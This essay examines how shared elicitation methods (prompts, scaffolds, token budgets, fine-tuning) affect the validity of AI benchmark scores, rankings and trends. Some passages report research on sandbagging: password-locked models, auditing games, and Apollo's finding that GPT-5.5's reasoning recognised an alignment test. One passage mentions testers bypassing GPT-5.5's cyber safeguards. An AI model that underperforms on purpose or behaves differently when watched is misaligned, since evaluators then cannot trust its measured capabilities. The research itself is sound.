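# The validity of capability benchmarks when elicitation methods are widely shared

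## Capability, elicitation and what a benchmark score claims

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose between models, and government institutes use them to judge how dangerous a new model might be. A score depends both on the model and on how the tester words the questions, whether they train the model for the test, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. Researchers call these choices elicitation. As good elicitation methods spread from a few laboratories into common use, scores rise even when the models stay the same, which makes it harder to know what a score or ranking means.

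Most of the models at issue are large language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark for such a model as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. Its example is the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match.

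A benchmark score of 90 percent describes a particular batch of answers. People want to know about the model's capability, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social scientists' term for such a thing, "construct", and contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model has intentions.

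Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference between a test score and an ability with a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An examiner shows him some vases and counts his correct verdicts. The count is evidence of Kevin's skill, but poor evidence if every vase comes from the Yuan dynasty. One could extend the example to elicitation, which corresponds to fixing the light in the room. In bad light, Kevin will make mistakes that have little to do with what he knows about vases.

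Where to draw the line between a model and its surroundings is a choice. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a score to each possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the method for picking the next token, hidden instructions from the developer, content filters and outside programs. On this account, nobody ever tests a model alone, since the core function can't process a question without other software. Testing a model as released, with no preparation for the particular benchmark, is therefore one choice of background conditions among many.

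### The four levers of elicitation

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training so that they can be measured at the level the evaluation calls for. The guide warns that testers who do too little elicitation will underestimate the model. It also warns that tuning the setup too closely to the test questions will produce a score that does not carry over to other questions. The elicitation gap is the difference between one tester's score and the score a better-equipped tester would get from the same model.

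Testers have four main ways to draw out a model's capability. The easiest is to change the prompt, which includes the wording, examples and instructions given with the question. A chatbot asked to split a restaurant bill may give a wrong total, then a right one after the user adds "work out each person's share first".

Extra training changes the model itself, and it is hard to classify as elicitation because it can also teach the model something new. For example, an insurance office might train a model on a few hundred of its completed claim forms, after which the model fills in new ones in the right layout. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation if it only makes behaviour the model could already reach more dependable, and as creation if it widens what the model can produce. The office elicited a capability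 if the model already understood claims and lacked only the layout, but created one if the forms taught it new rules. Both would raise the model's score on a test of claim forms, so a higher score alone does not show which happened.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. Someone who pastes a year of household receipts into a chat window and asks for the total is relying on the model's unaided arithmetic. The task is much easier for the same model if a scaffold lets it open a spreadsheet, run a sum, see any error message and try again. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which calls this software a "harness", notes that a model that never finishes a long task in a simple scaffold may finish it in one that saves its progress and retries failed steps.

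The inference budget is what the model may spend during the test, in tokens (the word-pieces it reads and writes), attempts, time or money. With a crossword clue, ten guesses are better than one, provided the crossing letters show which guess is right. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the arithmetic. If a model solves a question with probability p on a single attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is

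1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability of p = 0.1 of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. If those odds hold for every question, a tester who allows one attempt per question would report a score of roughly 10 percent, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success would report about 65 percent.

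The budget also reveals a disagreement about what "capability" means. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* counts a question as within a model's range if the model's probability of answering it correctly in a single attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts exceeds that threshold, but it does not "reliably succeed" in Harding and Sharadin's sense. The better definition seems to depend on the purpose. OpenAI notes that a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. A hospital with no easy way to identify the good answer would want the stricter definition.

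In practice, elicitation methods overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a technique in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, which requires a scaffold, a prompt for each copy and a larger budget.

### Three readings of one result

Readers can draw different kinds of conclusion from the same benchmark score, and each kind requires different things from the test. Suppose a model scores 72 percent on a set of programming tasks. One reader concludes that the model can write working programs of this kind, which is an absolute claim. Another compares the score with a rival's 65 and concludes that this model is the better programmer, which is a ranking. A third compares it with the 40 percent scored by the previous year's best model and concludes that AI programming is improving fast, which is a trend.

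An absolute claim about a model's capability needs strong elicitation, meaning the best credible setup that testers can find for the model under a stated budget. A model that succeeds at a task without cheating can do it under the setup used, but a failure may only reflect a bad prompt. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers report their result as a lower bound if performance is still climbing with a larger budget.

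Ranking models requires comparable conditions, and testers disagree about what those are. OpenAI advises holding the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either one shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. It acknowledges that a scaffold built for each model and task would elicit more capability, but considers this impractical for now. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that marking should always be the same for every model, but that the prompt and settings may have to differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model. A ranking can therefore depend on whether the tester takes fairness to mean identical treatment or equally good treatment.

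Benchmark scores show a reliable trend only if the tests are run under comparable conditions over the years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into classes. The error rate of the leading entries fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and computer vision researchers treated the fall as a measure of their field's progress. With language models, testing methods change along with the models. According to OpenAI, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, retested models when it enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software. Without the retesting, part of any rise on METR's chart could have come from the new software.

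### Validity and reliability

Psychologists and educators developed validity theory long ago to deal with the same difficulty in intelligence tests and school examinations. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine learning. In the version they adopt, validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and fail to support another. They write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. Stronger inferences need more assumptions. To conclude that a model would do equally well on new questions of the same type, one must assume, among other things, that the test questions were not used in building the model. To conclude that it has some general ability, one must also assume that other tests of the ability would give similar results and that the questions capture what makes up the ability.

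A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are good evidence about the capability it is meant to measure. Scores are weaker evidence when the benchmark leaves out part of that capability. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "poetry" benchmark with no haiku. Scores are also weaker evidence when they depend on something other than the capability. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1 percent required answers in a specific format that can itself be hard for models, so a model may lose marks for its punctuation on a test of reasoning. A clear prompt removes some of that interference and makes the score better evidence of reasoning. Training on the quirks of the test adds interference, because it raises the score without improving the reasoning.

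One check on construct validity is whether scores on two tests of the same capability agree (convergent validity), and agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Such checks matter most when the conclusion is broad. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Concluding that the system reasons like an expert mathematician would be a mistake, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems do not test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) criticize claims of general reasoning based on graduate-level exam questions for the same reason.

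External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers who want to know how a model will serve a company's customers to copy the prompts, conversational style and difficulty that those customers will bring. This can conflict with strong elicitation. A score that took a custom scaffold and a hundred attempts per question may be excellent evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, but poor evidence of what a customer will get in ordinary use.

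A measurement is reliable if a second run, or a second sample of questions, would give much the same result. Language models' answers vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. Some testers therefore repeat each question and report the spread, but many do not. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0 percent of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

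A pass rate can hide both how many tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four, so its pass rate is 60 percent. Another model solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. If it succeeds in 24 of its 40 attempts, its pass rate is also 60 percent.

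### Comparing two rankings

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings are often better supported than raw scores. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, models did 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same. Those models were image classifiers, which use no prompts or tools, so the result does not show that rankings would survive a change of elicitation. Some rankings are also unstable. In a contest to predict teenagers' life outcomes, randomly redrawing the test cases changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

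Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how far two rankings agree. Two rankings agree on a pair of models if both put the same one ahead. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Here are invented scores for three models from two testers, the second of whom has better elicitation methods.

| Model | First tester | Second tester |
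|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 78 |
| C | 60 | 84 |

Three models make three pairs. Both testers put A ahead of B and C, but they disagree about the order of B and C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed rankings −1. A single swap lowers tau a lot when there are so few models. Among ten models, which make 45 pairs, swapping two adjacent models leaves tau at about 0.96. Tau doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and a swap at the top of the list lowers it as much as a swap at the bottom.

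Every score in the table rose, by 10, 8 and 24 points. C's new score is stronger evidence that it can do these tasks, provided the second tester's methods drew out the capability and did not merely fit the test. But a buyer choosing between B and C now has two opposite rankings, and a chart of the best score over time would show a jump from 80 to 90 even though nobody had built a new model. Sharing elicitation methods can therefore improve the evidence for an absolute claim about capability while changing a ranking or distorting a trend, so whether it helps or harms a benchmark depends on which kind of claim the benchmark is used to support.

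## How elicitation methods spread and what gap remains

Elicitation methods reach new testers by four main routes. Researchers publish prompting methods, developers train techniques into the models, companies and institutes release scaffolds that anyone can run, and both developers and governments advise testers on how to use them. If these routes worked perfectly, a careful outsider would get the same score from a model as the company that built it. This already happens on some benchmarks, but there are signs that it does not happen on long tasks with many steps.

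### Four routes of diffusion

Prompting methods spread quickly because testers can easily copy them from papers. The best-known example is asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, which became popular in 2022. The instruction then moved into shared testing code. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, compared public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One template in a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI ends with "Let's think step by step", and one from OpenAI words the same request slightly differently. A tester who downloads either template can use the method without knowing about it.

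Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have built the same technique into "reasoning models", training them to work through intermediate steps whether or not the prompt asks for them. OpenAI's template for its later gpt-oss models leaves out the instruction to do so. According to Epoch AI, the wording of the prompt now usually makes little difference to how reasoning models score on simple benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond.

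Training a technique into a model spreads it further than publishing a paper does, because it reaches people who have never heard of the technique. It also complicates comparisons, since an old model and a new one may receive the same plain prompt while only the new one reasons before answering. Even a built-in technique can fail to run as the tester intends. When Epoch AI used gpt-oss through the intermediary OpenRouter, one of the companies hosting the model did not receive the setting for reasoning effort. The model performed equally well at all three levels, so a tester who selected "high" would have been mistaken in thinking the model was running at that level.

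Scaffolds take more work to build than prompts, but testers can now download good ones. Inspect is a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are products that let a model write and run software over many steps. METR ran both products inside Inspect using existing adapters, adding little more than a running count of the tokens left and retries for requests that timed out.

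People also use these products to build more specialised scaffolds. OpenAI reports that testers at the AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests, then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied it across many requests and turns of conversation. Codex, a general coding product, saved them some of the work of building their own elicitation tool.

Published advice covers parts of elicitation that the software leaves out. The AI Security Institute publishes a checklist, written to standardise elicitation across its own teams. It advises researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix the most glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. It also advises them to write up methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those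 from using five to twenty times as much computation in training. But it also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. A tester may therefore copy a published method exactly and get much less from it than its inventors did.

Developers know their own models best, and some now share that knowledge with outside evaluators. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI reported that it gives them specific guidance on "maximum elicitation". It also asks capability testers to treat Codex as a common floor for OpenAI models, meaning that they should run at least a baseline through the kind of interface users are likely to rely on, and not test only through a stripped-down connection to the model.

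Such a minimum standard prevents the worst under-elicitation, but it doesn't show how much higher a model could score. It also gives a company some influence over how outsiders test its products. A tester who followed the guidance for OpenAI's models and ran every other model in a bare scaffold would bias the comparison in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI's request covers tests of what a model can do, and the company treats comparisons between models as a separate kind of claim with its own requirements.

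### Evidence that outside testers have caught up

METR reports its results as "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR makes most of these measurements with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that METR was underestimating the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have put so much work into their own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. In February 2026, METR published a direct comparison of the scaffolds.

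The scaffolds differ a good deal. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe uses several copies of the model before each step. One suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Only the top-rated action is carried out. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper copies of the model to search through code or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company tuned its product for its own models.

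METR kept each model and its token budget the same and changed only the scaffold. To estimate the uncertainty, it used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test results and recalculates the time horizon for each. If the product's scaffold has the longer time horizon in about half of the samples, the data favour neither scaffold.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's product | Token budget | Resamples in which the product led |
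|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

With Opus 4.5, the two scaffolds were about equally likely to score higher. METR's own Triframe was more likely to score higher with GPT-5, but neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether the comparison was unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks where the products had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also looked for cheating, and it gave Opus 4.5 with Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

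Some of the remaining failures came from using the products without a human present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work from time to time.

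This is good evidence that METR was not missing a large gain available to anyone who installed Codex or Claude Code. Earlier trials with other models, from April 2025 onwards, had supported the same conclusion. But a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. METR thinks agents might do moderately better after small changes to the products, such as a prompt that tells them not to give up early. It also acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do much better in that scaffold than plain GPT-5, though it doubts this would more than double the time horizon. The comparison was only with publicly available products, so it could not have revealed any stronger scaffold that OpenAI or Anthropic had in-house.

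The result does differ from METR's earlier work. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that in 2024 METR found differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools). That finding concerned older models and scaffolds, so it is not a good estimate of the gap in 2026.

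On simple question-and-answer tests, the evidence that outsiders have caught up is stronger. Epoch AI reports that the GPQA Diamond scores published by developers match those from independent runs. It also tried different prompts and settings with gpt-oss, and the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by about as much. This is what one would expect from such a short test. With 198 questions, a score of 77 percent has a standard error of

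√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points. A benchmark of this size could not reliably detect a small elicitation gap. It would reveal a large one, though, and Epoch found none.

A tester has few ways to set up GPQA Diamond badly, because each prompt consists of a question, four possible answers and a short instruction. But for agentic tests, Epoch considers the scaffold the most important setup choice.

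### Evidence that a gap persists

Independent testers often get lower scores because of technical problems in how they access a model. Most use a programming interface, or API, and many use a common format that works with models from different companies. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through its own interface than through the common format. Epoch AI tested open models through various hosting companies and found that some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers short. Hosts were noticeably worse at serving new models than established ones, so independent testers face the most technical faults just after a release, when people most want their results.

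None of this involves a secret technique, and a tester who notices the fault can usually fix it. It is harder to notice that a scaffold lacks a feature a particular model needs. OpenAI gives an example from its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out attacks. GPT-5.5 performed better when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves the important details of a long run as its record grows. OpenAI concludes that a scaffold without compaction would under-elicit some models.

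This is consistent with METR's result, because METR compared complete scaffolds on its own tasks with two earlier models, while OpenAI looked at one feature on long cyber tasks. But OpenAI's example suggests how a tester who had caught up could fall behind again. A scaffold that was good enough for last year's models may lack something that matters for the next one, and the tester would see only a lower score. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, so replication by an outside group would be useful.

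Even people running a good scaffold may miss easy improvements. In a case study from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out an AI judge's hidden preferences by writing instructions for a second model that generated poems. It had a limited budget for having the poems scored. The experimenters told Opus that high scores were achievable and gave it general advice about searching for better ideas. They also replaced it after each submitted answer with a fresh copy that had the previous copy's notes. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget they tried.

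Simply telling the model to work harder was less effective. Most of those runs ended with a message from Opus that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average more than half of the budget was left over. The study covers one family of tasks, so it shows that large gains can be easy to miss, but not how common such gains are. Part of the gain may also have come from information that a user with a real problem often lacks, namely whether a near-perfect solution exists.

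Academic researchers are further behind than specialist testers. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields, using an AI model to extract the details. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

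The size of this gap is uncertain. Most papers don't give a test date, so the audit generally assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and could be placed on the scale, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap also mainly reflects researchers testing old or cheap models, rather than failing to get the best out of the model they chose.

The papers' omissions are more relevant to elicitation. Where the full text was available, only 21.2 percent of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was switched on. Of papers on models that can use tools, 5.6 percent disclosed whether the model had any. Only about 1 percent reported every setting that applied, although the share rose from 0.6 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in 2026. Researchers may have used tools without mentioning them, so these numbers don't measure how many models were under-elicited.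 But because so few papers report these settings, readers usually have no way to find out.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small shortfalls can build up. If nine settings each lowered the model's measured performance by a tenth, and the losses were independent, a tester would see 0.9^9, or about 39 percent, of what the model could do. They acknowledge that the settings interact in real use and that one can make up for another.

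### How anyone could know that elicitation is complete

All of these comparisons set one tester's score against another's. If both testers missed the same method, their scores would agree and both be wrong. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is hard to rule out. It defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill, would make it perform the task well. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a dictionary. Proving that a model lacks a capability would therefore mean ruling out every untried reasonable prompt.

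One way around this is to build a model whose best performance the experimenters already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give good answers when a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone without the password would think the model was bad at the task. The experimenters could then try an elicitation method without the password and see how much of the hidden performance it recovered.

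Extra training on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, sometimes even when each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed well below their ceiling no matter how many they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic elicited dangerous skills from Claude 3 by training it on examples from an earlier Claude.

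Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones, also often worked, but less reliably than training on good examples. If a model almost never produces a correct answer, there is little to reward. This slowed or prevented progress in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak one. However, testers may not have good examples to train on if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

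A deliberately hidden skill may also be easier to recover than one that a model has but rarely uses. The experimenters had trained their models to perform well with the password, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to elicit. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The experiments also covered only skills that a prompt could elicit, so they don't show what a model might do with better tools.

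In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one of the institute's teams trained some models to hide skills by underperforming on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those models. Reading transcripts and using special prompts mostly failed. Training a model on one worked example from the test restored full performance in every case. But the same training raised the scores of models that had nothing to hide, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

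An improvement after training could also mean that the model has learned something new. Two papers suggest that the amount of training needed can help distinguish learning a new skill from drawing out an existing one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) adjusted only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the internal numbers that training changes, and recovered up to half of the improvement that came from training the whole model on the task. Adjusting between a few thousand and tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured how much generally useful information a model takes in during training, and found that drawing out an existing skill required orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one to a similar level.

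If a tiny amount of training raises the score a lot, the tester has good reason to think the earlier score was too low. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the training may have been the wrong kind.

A tester assessing a particular danger may not need to find the full extent of a model's capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that when testers stand in for people who might misuse a model, the question is whether the testers have more labour and skill than those people. For example, it says a team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be better at eliciting capabilities. Such a team could not outdo the whole open-source AI community, but when that community publishes a better scaffold or training method, testers can read about it as easily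 as terrorists can.

Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. Elicitation that was sufficient in January could be inadequate by June if somebody has published a better scaffold, even if the model has not changed.

### What outside testers still lack

The hidden-skill experiments favour extra training, but many outsiders can't use it. The AI Security Institute points out that external testing organisations do not always get the access they need to train a model. Even with access, training on worked examples may be impractical for messy, open-ended tasks, because examples of perfect performance are hard to produce. Where a company offers a model only through an API, with no option to train it, outsiders must rely on prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets.

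Outsiders may also be unable to see a model's reasoning traces, which record its intermediate steps. OpenAI shares these where it considers them necessary for assessing deception or deliberate underperformance, and METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, have used this access since GPT-5. When testing GPT-5.5, Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so its answers gave little sign that it was holding back. But in 52 percent of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

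Money limits outsiders too. On a cyber range run by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at the highest budget. A government institute can afford such a test more easily than a university group. Even on the short GPQA Diamond test, Epoch AI saved money by running each open model only four times per hosting company, although testers usually average 8 to 32 runs. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends heavily on which outsider runs the test. METR can give a model millions of tokens and check the transcripts when something goes wrong, while a small academic team may have to use a cheap model and a single prompt.

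## What equal elicitation does to scores and rankings

If the elicitation gap closed and every tester could use the same good prompts, scaffolds and budgets on every model, scores would rise. The ranking might stay the same, change, or become too close to determine, depending mostly on whether the models gained equally.

### A simple model of a score

It helps to split a benchmark score into four parts:

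score = model's standing + common gain + interaction + noise

A model's standing is its score under some default setup, such as direct evaluation. The common gain is the average number of points an elicitation method adds across the models compared. The model-by-elicitation interaction, or interaction for short, is the difference between one model's gain and that average. Noise is random variation in the model's answers and in the choice of questions.

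The formula is a simplified explanation. Real scores don't add up this neatly, especially near the top of the scale, where a model that scores 95 percent can't gain another 15 points. But the formula shows why scores can rise across the board without changing a ranking. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the gain they share, so only interaction and noise can change their order.

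The table gives invented scores for three models under a default setup and in three cases of better elicitation.

| Case | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default setup | 40 | 50 | 60 | C, B, A |
| Equal gains | 55 | 65 | 75 | C, B, A |
| Unequal gains | 70 | 62 | 65 | A, C, B |
| Scores near the maximum | 96 | 97 | 98 | C, B, A |

If every model gains 15 points, a buyer looking for the best one would make the same choice as before, but someone using a threshold might not. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70 on a test of hacking skill, model C would now need them, although it had not changed. The new score is a useful correction if the developer chose 70 because a model at that level could do real damage. But if it chose 70 because no model came close under the old methods, it would have to reconsider what a score of 70 means.

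With unequal gains, A improves by 30 points, B by 12 and C by 5. The average gain is 15.7, almost the same as in the first case, so a report giving only the average would hide the difference. A model overtakes a higher-scoring one when its extra gain exceeds the original gap between them. A started 10 points behind B and gained 18 more, and it started 20 behind C and gained 25 more, so it passed both. B started 10 behind C and gained only 7 more, so it stayed behind. The old and new rankings therefore agree on one pair and disagree on two, and Kendall's tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −1/3.

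The scores alone cannot show which ranking is more valid, because A may have been losing marks to an unsuitable scaffold or may only have learned the quirks of the test.

In the last case, elicitation has raised every model's score almost to the maximum. The order is the same as at the start, but there is little reason to trust it. With 100 questions, a score of 97 percent has a standard error of √(0.97 × 0.03 / 100), or a little under 2 points. The gap between A and C is only 2 points, and its standard error is about 2.4, because both scores are uncertain. If the models' true success rates were 96 and 98 percent, A would still tie with C or beat it on about a quarter of 100-question tests. The test would need nearly 600 questions for a 2-point gap to be twice as large as its standard error.

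This is saturation, and good elicitation makes it happen sooner. The small gap may still matter to users, since A makes twice as many mistakes as C. METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of agent ability that raising reliability from 95 to 100 percent can be worth far more than raising it from 40 to 45.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, it deliberately limits them by using a simple scaffold and stopping each model at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but says that without the token limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon at all. It accepts a less accurate estimate of each model's capability to keep the models comparable.

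### What happens to trends

When people test old models with old elicitation methods and new models with new ones, the trend in scores combines improvements in the models with improvements in elicitation. Suppose last year's best model scored 40 with last year's methods, and this year's best scores 70 with this year's. A chart would show 30 points of progress. If the old model scores 55 when retested with the new methods, half of the apparent progress came from better elicitation.

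Even after retesting, the measured improvement from the old model to the new one may depend on which methods the tester uses. Suppose the tester also tries the new model with the old methods and it scores 50. The new model is then 10 points better than the old one under the old methods and 15 points better under the new ones. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the new model gained more from the change of method.

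Retesting can also put the older model at a disadvantage. If developers design a scaffold around the strengths of current models, an older model may do badly in it for reasons that have little to do with the task. Using one method throughout makes a trend consistent, but evaluators still have to choose the method.

### Four meanings of "equally well"

Testers who say they treated models equally could mean at least four things. They may have used the same recipe, meaning the same prompt, scaffold and settings, for every model. They may have given each model the same budget, or spent the same effort tuning the setup for each one, for example two days per model. Or they may have tried to get the best performance from each model, however long that took.

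Using the same elicitation recipe for every model is the easiest approach to check and repeat, but the recipe may suit the model on which the tester developed it. Equal tuning effort allows each model to have its own prompt, but two days of tuning will achieve more with a model whose developer publishes good advice. Testing each model at its own best comes closest to measuring what it can do, but nobody knows when they have reached that point, and a difference between two models' scores may be due to the skill of the people who tuned them.

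The right comparison depends on how the reader will use the result. A firm that wants to swap a new model into existing software should care most about scores obtained with the same recipe. A firm with a fixed monthly budget should compare scores at equal budgets, while a government worried about determined attackers needs to know each model's best score.

Two testers who each give both models the same budget can still rank the models differently if one tester's budget is larger than the other's. Suppose model A scores 40 percent with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points each time the budget grows tenfold, while model B scores 50 percent with 1 million tokens and gains only 3 points. B leads by 10 points at 1 million tokens, but A leads by 4 points at 100 million.

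| Tokens per task | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 50 |
| 10 million | 50 | 53 |
| 27 million | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 100 million | 60 | 56 |

If x is the number of tenfold increases above 1 million tokens, the curves meet where

40 + 10x = 50 + 3x

so x = 10/7, which is about 27 million tokens. A tester who stops at 10 million ranks B first, and one who continues to 100 million ranks A first. Each has given both models exactly the same allowance.

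The ranking also depends on the target score when we compare how many tokens each model needs to reach it. B reaches 50 percent with a tenth of the tokens that A needs. To reach 60 percent, A needs 100 million tokens and B would need more than 2 billion. We also can't find each model's best score by extending the lines indefinitely, because scores may level off. If A levelled off at 52 percent, it would never catch B.

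Evaluators also have to specify how the model may use its token budget. One run of 10 million tokens lets a model explore and correct its mistakes, while ten runs of 1 million give it ten fresh starts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens on a single puzzle about packing shapes. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. Under the Elo formula, the three-session result would win about 82 percent of comparisons with the former and 89 percent with the latter.

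Liu and colleagues also worked out how much a model should gain merely by starting again and keeping its best attempt. Imagine n attempts in one group and m in another, all equally likely to be the best. The first group contains the best attempt with probability n / (n + m), so its odds of winning are n to m. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points, whatever the task. Liu and colleagues ran four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on 14 open-ended problems. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget when budgets were small, but across the pooled problems, all four gained less than that at the largest budgets. At that stage, starting afresh would have been a better use of tokens than continuing the same session. The most effective way to run an agent can thus depend on the budget, and the budget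 at which it changes may differ between agents.

### What larger budgets do to real scores

AISI has published much of the evidence on token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That increase could move the model past a threshold in a risk assessment, as happened to C in the first invented case.

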